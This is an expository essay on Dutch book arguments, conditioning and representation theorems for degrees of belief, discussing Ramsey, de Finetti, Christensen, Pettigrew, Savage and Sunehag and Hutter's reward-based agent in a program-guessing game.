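To choose the first two bets, the bookmaker also has to know how the agent will respond to 01. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that he therefore can't exploit an agent with no fixed plan. If the agent has a plan but may abandon it, the bookmaker can hedge against that only if the agent has a definite probability of following the plan.

A bookmaker's guaranteed profit exposes a fault in the agent only if the bookmaker knows nothing beyond the agent's present beliefs and its rule for changing them. The philosopher Anna Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, imagines someone who thinks in the morning that the cricket has a 1/2 chance of being cancelled. By lunchtime dark clouds have gathered, and she thinks the chance is 3/4. A bookmaker who foresaw this could buy a ticket from her for £0.50 that pays £1 if the cricket is cancelled, then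 sell it back to her for £0.75, but nobody would call her unreasonable for changing her mind when she saw the clouds.

The argument thus counts against planning to depart from conditioning, but it doesn't show that an agent must have a plan or follow the one it has. Sunehag and Hutter's agent is less able than a person to avoid the argument on these grounds, because they describe it by a decision rule for every time and every table. A bookmaker who can read those rules knows the agent's plan, even if the agent doesn't think of itself as having one.

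David Christensen raised the deeper objection that bets made at different times can add up to a sure loss even if each fits everything the bettor believes when she makes it. Her verdicts conflict with each other only when the bets that guarantee the loss are made at a single time. Christensen compares a bettor who changes her mind to two people who disagree and share their money. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from one and sell it to the other at a higher price, so the pair is bound to lose even though neither person is inconsistent.

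The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the agent holds its plan at a single time. The agent that plans to lower its probability for 0101 to 1/2 after seeing 01 also now gives 0101 probability 2/3 conditional on 01. These two present attitudes are in tension even before anyone offers a bet. But the plan concerns what the agent will believe later, while 2/3 is what it believes now on the supposition of 01, so they conflict less directly than verdicts on bets offered at the same time. Christensen's objection still applies to an agent with no plan.

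### Reflection

Van Fraassen used bets made at different times to defend his Reflection principle, which requires an agent to trust its own later beliefs. On the supposition that its later probability for A will be r, the agent's present probability for A must also be r. An agent that is certain it will condition on the coming bits meets this requirement automatically. In the four-program example, the probability of 0101 after two bits will be 2/3 if the sequence begins with 01 and 0 otherwise. The agent's present probability for 0101, given that the sequence begins with 01, is already 2/3.

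Most philosophers find the principle too strong for people in general. Mahtani illustrates the difficulty with two characters who have the same probabilities. Fred is a science student who gives his favourite hypothesis a probability of 0.7 conditional on an experiment succeeding, and gives success a probability of 0.2. If the experiment does succeed, he will get excited and raise his probability for the hypothesis to 0.9 instead of 0.7. Bets like those above cost him £0.04 for certain, which is the 0.2 difference multiplied by the 0.2 probability of success.

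Delia gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and give the claim a probability of 0.9. Being drunk is no evidence about kebabs, so her probability conditional on this happening is still 0.7. She violates Reflection, and the same bets cost her the same £0.04, but it is sensible for her to distrust her drunken judgment. Christensen's own example is a drug that will convince the person who has just taken it that he can fly. Knowing that he will soon be convinced shouldn't make him think now that he is more likely to be able to fly.

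If Delia is blameless, a sure loss from bets at two times can't by itself prove that an agent is irrational at the earlier time. Richard Pettigrew attributes the loss to the way Delia's beliefs will change. On his account, the bets show in both cases that the agent departs from conditioning, not that violating Reflection is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that anyone who violates Reflection faces the loss whatever she later believes, and whether or not she has adopted a rule for changing her beliefs.

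Mahtani proposes a stricter test, on which bets reveal a fault only if they would lose under every interpretation of their non-logical words. Some of Delia's bets are about her own future belief. If we reinterpret the words that describe that belief, those bets can pay off differently while her actual belief still triggers the last bet. Under one such reinterpretation, she gains £0.06. Fred's bets lose however we interpret the claims about his experiment and his hypothesis. By this test, then, Delia's bets don't reveal a fault, and Fred's do only if the bookmaker is allowed to know his updating rule beforehand. Mahtani leaves open whether that is allowed.

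One of Mahtani's reasons for caution is forgetting. Someone who is certain that she is eating meatballs tonight may, a year from now, give a probability of only 0.1 to having eaten them, although nothing she learns in between counts against it. Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so she breaks the rule, but forgetting a dinner isn't incoherent. Mahtani considers an amended rule that applies only if the agent's total evidence is its old evidence plus something new. An agent in the guessing game meets that condition if it keeps the whole string, but may not if it has to delete early bits to save memory, because it can no longer tell which programs those bits ruled out.

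### Expected reward and expected accuracy

Conditioning also has a defence that needs no bookmaker. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents an argument of P. M. Brown's in which an agent compares updating rules before the evidence arrives, using its present probabilities. Let c(w) be the probability of outcome w, c(E) the probability of evidence E, and U(a, w) the reward for act a in outcome w. If a* is the best act after conditioning on E, then for every other act a

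Σ c(w)/c(E) × U(a*, w) ≥ Σ c(w)/c(E) × U(a, w),

where both sums run over the outcomes in E. Multiply both sides by c(E), then add up the inequalities for all the possible pieces of evidence. On the left is the expected reward of planning to condition, and on the right is that of any other plan. Conditioning therefore never does worse in expectation, and it does better if its choice is ever the only best one.

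In the four-program example, the prizes are 2 for correctly naming 0101 and 3 for correctly naming 0110. Judged from the start, naming 0101 after 01 adds 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 to the expected reward, and naming 0110 adds 3 × 1/8 = 0.375. The agent that plans to move to 1/2 will name 0110, so it expects its plan to earn 0.125 less than naming 0101 would.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, make the same comparison using accuracy instead of practical reward. They give each state of belief an epistemic utility, which depends on the beliefs and on what is true, and prove that under certain conditions conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the result from strict propriety.

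The agent initially assigns probability 2/3 to 0101 if the sequence begins with 01. Under the quadratic reward, −(q − x)², a later belief of 2/3 then has an expected score of −2/9, while a later belief of 1/2 has an expected score of −1/4, which is 1/36 lower. The sequence begins with 01 with probability 3/8, so planning to move to 1/2 lowers the overall expected score by 1/96.

This argument can't establish that the agent has probabilities, because that is one of its premises. It also uses the agent's earlier beliefs to evaluate its later ones. Suppose the agent moves to 1/2 after seeing 01, instead of the 2/3 that conditioning gives. By its new beliefs, 1/2 has an expected score of −1/4 and 2/3 has an expected score of −5/18, so it now thinks conditioning would have been a mistake. Under a strictly proper score, any agent with probabilities expects its own to score best. Greaves and Wallace's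 result therefore shows which plan an agent should make, as the betting argument does, but it gives an agent that has already adopted other beliefs no reason to switch to the ones conditioning would have given.

R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew avoid relying on the agent's expectations. In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* they argue that if an agent plans not to condition, some other combination of starting beliefs and plan is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose that the agent gives "some other beginning", 0101 and 0110 probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and plans to hold 0.5 and 0.5 after 01. Compare it with an agent that starts with 0.62, 0.20 and 0.18 and plans to hold 0.55 and 0.45. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of all three probabilities before and after the first two bits:

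| What is true | Original beliefs and plan | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Some other beginning | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| 0101 | 1.469 | 1.462 |
| 0110 | 1.719 | 1.702 |

The alternative, which is much closer to conditioning, has a smaller total error in every case. But that total adds errors made at different times, just as the bookmaker adds up money lost at different times. Someone who accepts Christensen's comparison with two people can ask why an agent's earlier and later beliefs should be scored together.

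## What does the threat of a sure loss at betting show?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. In Sunehag and Hutter's proof, Dutch books matter only because the axioms forbid accepting a sure loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used these sets of bets to argue directly that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

Ramsey and de Finetti reached the idea independently. According to Gillies's *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti had worked out his theory by April 1928, first published it in 1930, and in 1937 gave the account that Gillies prefers.

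### Ramsey and de Finetti

Ramsey concluded that a degree of belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief. He argued that it can't be the strength of a feeling, because nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. The traditional way to measure it is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept, and Ramsey thought this method basically sound. He considered betting an ordinary part of life, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

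Ramsey mentions the losing bettor only in passing. His main argument concerns preferences between options. He thought that beliefs that break the laws of probability also break the laws of preference. The choice of a person with such beliefs would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ramsey called this absurd, and added that a cunning bettor could profit from it.

De Finetti began with a bet. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B for a number q, his price per unit of stake for a bet on some event. She then chooses the stake S. Mr B pays her qS, and she pays him S if the event happens. She may choose a negative S, which makes Mr B the seller of the bet. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which, he has to name the price he thinks is right.

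De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with this price, and called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Coherence doesn't require the person to know anything about the subject. De Finetti used to have his students name prices for Italian football results. The porter also took part, and nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

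De Finetti measured stakes in small sums of money, at least in his early papers. Ramsey objected that people may not take small bets seriously, and he measured stakes in utility. Gillies sides with de Finetti because he doubts that anyone can compare the utility of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. This disagreement doesn't affect the argument about the guessing game, because the rewards in that game are already on a utility scale.

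### From prices to probabilities

Suppose an agent pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A is false. It has paid 1.20, and exactly one ticket will pay out, so it loses 0.20 whatever happens. If the agent instead sold each ticket for 0.30, a bookmaker could buy both for 0.60 and collect 1, and the agent would lose 0.40.

The same method gives the addition rule. Let the agent's prices be a for a ticket on T1, b for a ticket on T2, and c for a ticket on "T1 or T2". Suppose that c is less than a + b. The bookmaker sells the agent the two separate tickets and buys the joint ticket from it. The agent's rewards are:

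| Hidden program | Buys ticket on T1 | Buys ticket on T2 | Sells ticket on "T1 or T2" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 − a | −b | c − 1 | c − a − b |
| T2 | −a | 1 − b | c − 1 | c − a − b |
| Any other | −a | −b | c | c − a − b |

With prices of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.1 in every row. If c is greater than a + b, the bookmaker takes the other side of all three bets. The agent is therefore safe only if c = a + b.

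If the agent's prices break one of the remaining rules of probability, the bookmaker can exploit this with a single bet. If the agent's price for a ticket that is certain to pay 1 is 0.9, the bookmaker buys it and makes 0.1. If its price for some ticket is below zero, the agent will pay someone to take away a ticket that might win. In general, if an agent's prices break any of the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. This result is called the Dutch book theorem.

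This would be a poor reason to obey the rules if agents that obeyed them were equally exposed. The converse theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, shows that they are not. If the prices are probabilities, every ticket at its own price has an expected reward of zero, and so does any finite combination of such bets, bought or sold. A combination that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected reward, so there can't be one. (Infinite combinations raise the problem of countable additivity.)

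### Either probabilities or a sure loss

A more general result covers contracts of every kind, not just tickets. It belongs to a family known as theorems of the alternative. Take finitely many outcomes and any set of contracts that an agent accepts. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some list of probabilities gives every contract in the set an expected reward of zero or more.
- Some finite combination of contracts from the set, in non-negative amounts, loses in every outcome.

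Either some combination of the bets an agent accepts loses in every outcome, or some assignment of probabilities gives every accepted bet a non-negative expected reward. Both can't be true, because the losing combination would have an expected reward that is both negative and not negative. To see that one must be true, suppose that no combination loses in every outcome. The combinations then form a convex cone that doesn't overlap the region of sure losses, so a flat surface separates the cone from that region and gives the probabilities, as in Sunehag and Hutter's proof.

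The agent that pays 0.60 for each ticket accepts the contracts (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4). The first has a non-negative expected reward only if the probability of A is at least 0.6, and the second only if it is at most 0.4. No probability meets both conditions, so the theorem guarantees that some combination of the contracts always loses. Here their sum is (−0.2, −0.2), a loss of 0.2 whether or not A is true.

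If the agent pays at most 0.3 for a ticket on A and at most 0.5 for one against it, every probability for A from 0.3 to 0.5 fits. The agent can't be made to lose for certain, but its behaviour doesn't determine a single probability. De Finetti excludes this agent by requiring Mr B to take either side at one price. For tickets, this requirement serves the same purpose as completeness and symmetry among the rationality axioms. Closure under sums and the sure-gains axiom exclude a losing combination, which is enough to show that some probabilities fit the accepted contracts. Completeness and symmetry are needed to show that only one list of probabilities fits.

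The same mathematics underlies the pricing of financial assets. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, presents de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as a single statement about finitely many outcomes. If traders can take either side of each gamble in any amount, then either some combination of gambles is an arbitrage, meaning that it never loses and sometimes gains, or there are strictly positive weights on the outcomes that make every gamble fair.

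This standard is stricter than avoiding a sure loss. It excludes the earlier agent that ignores outcome 2 and accepts (0, −1), because whoever takes the other side could win without risking a loss.

Suppose, for example, that a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow, with no interest on loans. The share is fairly priced if the weight p on a rise satisfies 20p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. An option that pays 15 if the share rises should then cost 5. If it costs 6, a trader can make a sure profit of 1 by selling one option and buying half a share. If the share rises, she gains 10 on the half share and loses 9 on the option. If it falls, she loses 5 on the half share and keeps the 6 she was paid for the option.

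But the weight of 1/3 need not be anybody's degree of belief. Every trader might think the share has a 60% chance of rising and still pay no more than 100 for it because they dislike the risk. The theorem shows that prices which allow no arbitrage behave like probabilities. The betting argument needs a further premise connecting beliefs with prices to reach a conclusion about beliefs.

### Refusing to bet

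Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, sets out the argument's three premises. One is the Dutch book theorem. Another, which he calls Ramsey's Thesis, is that an agent who believes a proposition to degree q must pay any price below q for a ticket worth 1 if the proposition is true, and refuse any price above q. The last is that beliefs are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than some other series would. The theorem is beyond dispute, so a critic has to reject one of the other two premises.

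The simplest objection is that an agent can decline to bet. Its beliefs might commit it to a sure loss in theory, but it loses nothing if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to deal with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a reply that assumes forced betting, where the agent must post prices and its opponent then chooses the stakes and sides. If the opponent also wants to make as much money as possible, posting coherent prices is clearly prudent.

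Prudent prices may still differ from reasonable beliefs. Suppose the forced bet is on whether the millionth digit printed by a particular program is 1, and the agent has no time to run the program. The answer is a mathematical fact, so any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss to an opponent who knows it. A price of 0 or 1 might be right and so avoid the loss, but a degree of belief of 1/2 fits the agent's evidence much better.

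Sunehag and Hutter's agent can't avoid a sure loss by declining a contract, because rejecting one commits it to accepting the opposite one. Anyone who thinks an agent may decline both contracts must therefore reject completeness, whether or not a bookmaker is involved.

### Sure gains

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that a bookmaker can also lose. If the agent with two prices of 0.60 sells both tickets instead of buying them, it collects 1.20, pays out 1, and is certain to gain 0.20. Hájek called this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them.

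He also showed how to repair the argument. The original version considers only bets at the agent's own prices, but a sensible agent also accepts bets at better prices. For example, if a coherent agent values each of the two tickets at 0.50 and someone offers to buy them for 0.60 each, it sells both and gains 0.20 for certain. Coherent agents can therefore have sure gains too, but they can't have sure losses, because every bet they accept has an expected reward of zero or more.

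The repair leaves one awkward case, an agent surrounded by generous bookmakers who always buy at whatever price it posts. This agent would profit from posting 0.60 twice. The opportunity doesn't arise in the guessing game, because the reward table is given in advance and doesn't depend on the agent's verdicts. But the case shows that the argument can't rest on predicting how much money incoherent agents will lose.

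### When expected reward forbids the fair price

Brian Hedden attacked the connection between beliefs and prices in 2013. He argued that an agent should judge a bet by its expected reward, even if its degrees of belief are incoherent. This can conflict with Ramsey's Thesis. Pettigrew's example is Cináed, who is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a ticket that will cost him £100 if it rains. By Ramsey's Thesis the ticket is worth £60, so he must sell. But the expected reward of selling is

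0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

so he should refuse.

If we work out the rest of Cináed's prices in the same way, they no longer reveal his incoherence. The price at which buying and selling a £100 ticket both have an expected reward of zero is £75 for rain and £25 for no rain. These add up to £100, as they would for someone with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The agent that is 60% confident of A and 60% confident of its opposite would likewise price each ticket at 0.50 and avoid the sure loss of 0.20. Ramsey's Thesis leaves out the agent's confidence that the ticket will lose. It gives the same prices as expected reward only if that confidence is one minus the confidence that the ticket will win, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

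Pettigrew offers two replies. The milder one is that an incoherent agent may follow either rule. Its beliefs then permit a sure loss without requiring one, and he thinks that this is enough to make them irrational. The other reply accepts Hedden's rule and looks for bad choices that aren't sets of bets. Put in terms of three programs, his example concerns an agent with these degrees of belief:

- 0.8 for "T1 or T2", and 0 for T3
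- 0.7 for T1, and 0 for "T2 or T3"

The agent has two options:

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

Option A is better whichever program is running, but the agent prefers B because its degrees of belief add up to 0.7 when it groups the programs one way and 0.8 when it groups them another way. Pettigrew proves that an agent that maximises expected reward never makes such choices exactly when its degrees of belief are probabilities multiplied by a fixed positive number no greater than 1.

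The proof relies on the agent grouping the outcomes differently for different options. If it always added up over T1, T2 and T3 separately, the total weight would be the same for A and B, and it would choose A. Its choices would then not depend on its opinion about "T1 or T2", so they couldn't reveal that it was incoherent.

Pettigrew's theorem also does not fix the scale of the beliefs. For example, Dima and Esther both have zero confidence that it will stay dry, but Dima's confidence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. By Hedden's rule, both should pay up to £100 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks Dima is surely allowed to refuse to pay £99, and he uses Ramsey's Thesis again for this special case to show that a person's confidence in rain and in dry weather must add up to 1.

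Sunehag and Hutter don't need this last step. Their probabilities summarize the agent's verdicts, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any verdict. If Dima and Esther accept the same contracts, the theorem assigns them the same beliefs. The drawback of this simplicity is that the theorem can't distinguish a confident agent from a doubtful one unless the difference affects what they choose.

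### A loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of the betting argument agree that the money isn't the point. They take the sure loss to reveal an inconsistency that was there before anyone offered a bet. On Ramsey's view, it is an inconsistency of preference. An agent that pays 0.3 and 0.2 for separate tickets on T1 and T2, but only 0.4 for a joint ticket, puts two values on the same payoffs. (This assumes that the value of the pair is the sum of the separate values, the assumption behind closure under sums.)

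Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks that this puts the fault in the wrong place. It would be a fault in the agent's beliefs only if beliefs consisted at least partly of preferences, and he gives two reasons to doubt that they do. First, we can imagine beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident of P than of "P or Q", something is wrong with its beliefs, although it has no preferences to be inconsistent. Second, even in people who do have preferences, a strong belief in P can fail to produce an equally strong belief in "P or Q", which is why the laws of probability are interesting as a standard. If that connection can fail, so can the connection between believing P and wanting a prize that depends on P.

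Christensen proposes a looser connection between beliefs and bets. A degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, meaning that it justifies judging the bet fair, other things being equal. The agent need not be willing to bet. If its beliefs sanction a set of odds that anyone could exploit without knowing any facts about the world, then the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs. He claims only intuitive support, not a conclusive proof, for treating the laws of probability as the counterpart of logical consistency.

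Christensen also considers the objection that the argument is circular, because it matches beliefs to odds in the way expected utility theory does, and that theory already assumes probabilities. He answers that someone who knows nothing of the laws of probability can still see that being more confident justifies accepting worse odds in a bet. His answer is plausible about the general direction, but Cináed's case shows that it doesn't settle the exact price. A confidence of 60% justifies paying £60 by one natural rule and £75 by another.

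Another difficulty, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that beliefs may sanction two bets separately without sanctioning them together. In 2004 Christensen responded by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each unit of it equally. A simple agent with incoherent beliefs sanctions bets that are certain to lose it money, the only thing it values. He concluded that the beliefs themselves are defective, and would be equally defective in anyone else. The Encyclopedia objects that the argument shows a fault only in the combination of those beliefs with those simple preferences, and that the same beliefs might do no harm alongside different preferences.

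This objection is weaker in the guessing game. Sunehag and Hutter's agent is a simple agent by design, with reward in place of money, and their theorem is about how such an agent chooses. The theorem doesn't depend on what the same beliefs would be worth to an agent that wanted something else. But if Christensen is right that beliefs are distinct from preferences, consistent choices don't by themselves show that the agent has the corresponding beliefs.

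## Can beliefs be derived from preferences when rewards are not given?

In the guessing game, the reward table fixes how much each result is worth before the agent chooses. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana has no such table, so an observer who sees only their preferences has to infer both how likely they think each outcome is and how much they value it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), Savage (1954), and Anscombe and Aumann (1963) each proved a theorem about preferences of this kind. The theorems differ in what the observer starts with, and Anscombe and Aumann's falls between the other two.

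| Theorem | Numbers given at the start | What the agent ranks | Numbers derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The chance of each outcome | Lotteries with known chances | Utilities |
| Savage | None | Acts, which give a prize in each outcome | Probabilities and utilities |
| Anscombe and Aumann | The chances on a lottery wheel | Acts whose prizes are lotteries | Probabilities and utilities |
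| Sunehag and Hutter | Rewards | Contracts | Probabilities |

### Utilities from known chances

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with a choice between an apple, a banana and chocolate. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries over these prizes, and its rankings can't be circular. The independence axiom concerns two coins with the same chance of heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana must prefer the coin that can give an apple, whatever the chance of heads.

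The continuity axiom for lotteries, which is different from the one for contracts, lets us assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose the agent likes apples best and chocolate least. By continuity, some weighted coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is exactly as good as a banana. If that coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and we give an apple a utility of 1 and chocolate a utility of 0, a banana has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace the banana in any lottery with this coin. Every lottery then reduces to a chance of getting an apple rather than chocolate, and the agent ranks lotteries by that chance, which is their expected utility. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

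We can't use the method to learn what the agent believes, because the observer has to know the chances beforehand. In the guessing game, nobody tells the agent the chance that the hidden program is T2.

### Savage's sure-thing principle

Savage began with acts, each of which gives the agent some prize in each possible outcome. He introduced his best-known principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result.

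The axiom in Savage's theorem is more general. If two acts give the same prize whenever some event fails to happen, the agent's preference between them can't depend on what that shared prize is. Here are four acts for the three-program game:

| Act | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | apple | banana | chocolate |
| B | banana | apple | chocolate |
| C | apple | banana | apple |
| D | banana | apple | apple |

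If the program is T3, acts A and B give the same prize as each other, and so do C and D. An agent that prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. Without this axiom, an agent that likes apples best could seem to think T1 more probable than T2 when it chooses between A and B, but less probable when it chooses between C and D. Daniel Ellsberg described choices like these that many people make. For contracts, the axiom already follows from Sunehag and Hutter's definition of preference, in which any reward that two contracts share cancels out.

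Savage could then define one event as more probable than another if the agent would rather receive a prize if the first occurs than if the second does. A further axiom requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize is.

These comparisons only put events in order. To get numbers, the observer can have the agent compare bets on the program with bets on coin tosses. Suppose the agent considers the eight results of three tosses equally likely, and prefers a bet on T1 to a bet on a set of four results, but prefers a bet on a set of five to a bet on T1. Its probability for T1 is then between 4/8 and 5/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 results, which would narrow the range to less than a thousandth. Once every event has a probability, acts become lotteries with known chances, and the observer can find the utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

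One of Savage's axioms requires that the agent can divide the possibilities into pieces as improbable as it likes. In the guessing game, a single program can't be divided. If the only outcomes were T1, T2, T3 and so on, an agent that obeyed Savage's axioms would therefore have to give every program probability zero, as in de Finetti's lottery. We can avoid this by making each outcome a program together with an endless series of coin tosses, but the agent then has to judge many bets that have nothing to do with the sequence it is trying to predict.

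### A lottery wheel

Anscombe and Aumann built the coins into the prizes. In each outcome, an act gives the agent a lottery with known chances, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. These chances can be whatever the observer needs, so the theorem works even with three programs.

To find the agent's probability for T1, the observer looks for the chance q₁ at which the agent is indifferent between winning a prize if the program is T1 and winning the same prize with chance q₁ on the wheel. The observer finds q₂ and q₃ in the same way.

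These numbers must add up to one. Suppose the wheel picks one of the three programs, each with chance 1/3, and the agent wins if the wheel picks the hidden program. If the wheel spins first, the agent gets a bet on T1, T2 or T3, which is as good as a chance of q₁, q₂ or q₃, so the whole gamble is as good as a chance of (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3. If the wheel spins after the hidden program is revealed, the agent has a 1/3 chance of winning whichever program it is. Anscombe and Aumann assume that the order makes no difference to the agent, so q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1.

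The agent never holds more than one bet in this argument, so Schick's objection to adding up bets doesn't apply. A critic would have to reject independence or the assumption about order instead.

### One set of choices, many beliefs

Suppose a farmer will pay the same price for a ticket worth £100 if next year is wet as for one worth £100 if there is a drought. He may think a wet year and a drought are equally likely. Or he may think a drought has a probability of only 0.2, but that money would be worth four times as much to him in a drought because his crops would have failed.

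| | Wet year | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of a unit of money | 1 | 1 |
| Belief × value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other beliefs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of a unit of money | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Belief × value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected value of a bet depends only on the products of belief and value, which are the same in both cases, so no bet on the weather can show which beliefs the farmer has. In general, if beliefs p_j with values s_j fit an agent's choices, so do any other positive probabilities q_j if we change the values to p_j s_j / q_j.

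Savage's axioms allow this. They require the farmer to prefer more money to less in both kinds of year, and they require that the size of the prize not affect which event he would rather bet on. His preferences meet both requirements. The theorem guarantees that exactly one set of probabilities fits his choices if a prize is worth the same to him in every outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that this condition holds.

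Economists have looked for more evidence to settle the matter. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use how an agent's preferences change when it learns more about the likelihood of each outcome. Suppose the farmer comes to accept that the chance of a drought is exactly 1/2, and will now pay four times as much for the drought ticket as for the other. Since the chances are equal, money must be worth four times as much to him in a drought. His original probability for a drought was therefore 0.2.

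This example works because the farmer learns the chance itself. But in the guessing game, a new bit only rules out some programs and leaves the ratios between the products p_j s_j unchanged for the rest. So if two sets of beliefs and values both fit the agent's choices before the bit, they will both still fit afterwards.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine an outcome with a reward, such as "a drought and £100". But nobody can sell the farmer a lottery that determines the weather, so an observer would have to ask him what he would prefer. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of axioms for these cases and finds that only one guarantees a unique set of probabilities. That system's probabilities may differ from Anscombe and Aumann's, even when the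 agent's preferences show no sign that values depend on the outcome.

Sunehag and Hutter avoid the problem by taking rewards as given. They therefore assume that one unit of reward is worth the same to the agent whichever program is running. Without that assumption, their theorem would still describe the agent's decisions, but each weight p_j would be a product of belief and value.

### Expected reward and relative reward

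Sunehag and Hutter use the same freedom when they consider agents whose actions affect what happens. Let V be the total reward that a policy (a full plan of action) earns in some environment, and let V* be the most that any policy could earn there. An agent can maximise the expected value of either V or V/V*, the share of the best possible reward that it obtains. An agent that maximises expected V and gives each environment a weight w makes the same choices as one that maximises expected V/V* and gives each environment a weight proportional to w × V*.

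Suppose that there are two environments, and that the most an agent can earn is 4 in one and 1 in the other. An agent with beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 that maximises expected reward then chooses exactly as an agent with beliefs 0.8 and 0.2 that maximises expected relative reward. These are the farmer's two sets of beliefs. (With infinitely many environments, the translation to relative reward needs an upper bound on V*, and the translation back needs a lower bound above zero.)

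Sunehag and Hutter note that the two criteria start to differ once the agent updates its beliefs. An example shows why. Both environments pay 0.5 at the first step, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing. The most that it can still earn is now 3.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. It has to choose between two policies:

| Policy | Still to earn, first environment | Still to earn, second environment | Expected reward, beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected relative reward, beliefs 0.8 and 0.2 |
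|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Q | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.84 |

The agent that maximises expected reward chooses P, as it would have at the start. The agent that maximises relative reward also preferred P at the start, by 0.90 to 0.86, but now switches to Q because it divides by the rewards still available, 3.5 and 0.5, instead of the original 4 and 1. If it kept dividing by 4 and 1, the two agents would continue to make the same choices, however many bits they saw.

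### Is choosing as if you believed something the same as believing it?

Even if a reward is worth the same in every outcome and a single list of probabilities fits all of an agent's choices, we still need a reason to call those probabilities the agent's beliefs. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls the missing premise Representation Accuracy, which states that if an agent's preferences fit a unique set of probabilities and utilities, then these are the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities.

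The philosopher Lyle Zynda challenged this premise. He argued that if an agent's choices fit a set of probabilities, they fit another set of degrees of belief equally well, one that breaks the laws of probability and is combined with the utilities by a different rule. For example, take the agent that maximises expected reward with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for T1, T2 and T3. We could instead describe it as having degrees of belief of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and multiplying each reward by the square root of the corresponding degree of belief. The agent makes the same choices under both descriptions, but the second set of beliefs adds up to 0.46 instead of 1.

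One reply is that having a belief just means that the best description of an agent's choices includes that belief. Patrick Maher, whom Christensen quotes, understands probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On his view, it is correct to attribute certain probabilities to someone if they are part of the interpretation that makes the best sense of that person's preferences. Zynda accepts this view and thinks that, if we give up full realism about beliefs, we can use openly practical reasons to prefer the description that obeys the laws of probability.

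Christensen objects that beliefs explain much more than choices. A man in a film becomes more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. An athlete performs badly because she doubts that she will succeed. Patients who are confident that they are taking an effective medicine often improve without choosing to, sometimes in ways that doctors can measure. If a belief were only a disposition to prefer certain bets, it would be a mystery why someone inclined to bet on an intruder also tends to feel afraid. The obvious explanation is that a single state, the belief, causes both.

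The description that best fits a person's choices might therefore fit their fears and inferences badly. If it does, Christensen thinks the best overall account of the person may not be the one that fits their choices perfectly.

Some defenders answer that they mean only belief as a basis for action. Christensen replies that a person doesn't have one state of opinion for choosing and another for everything else. His solution, as with the betting argument, is to treat defective preferences as a sign of defective beliefs without defining beliefs by preferences.

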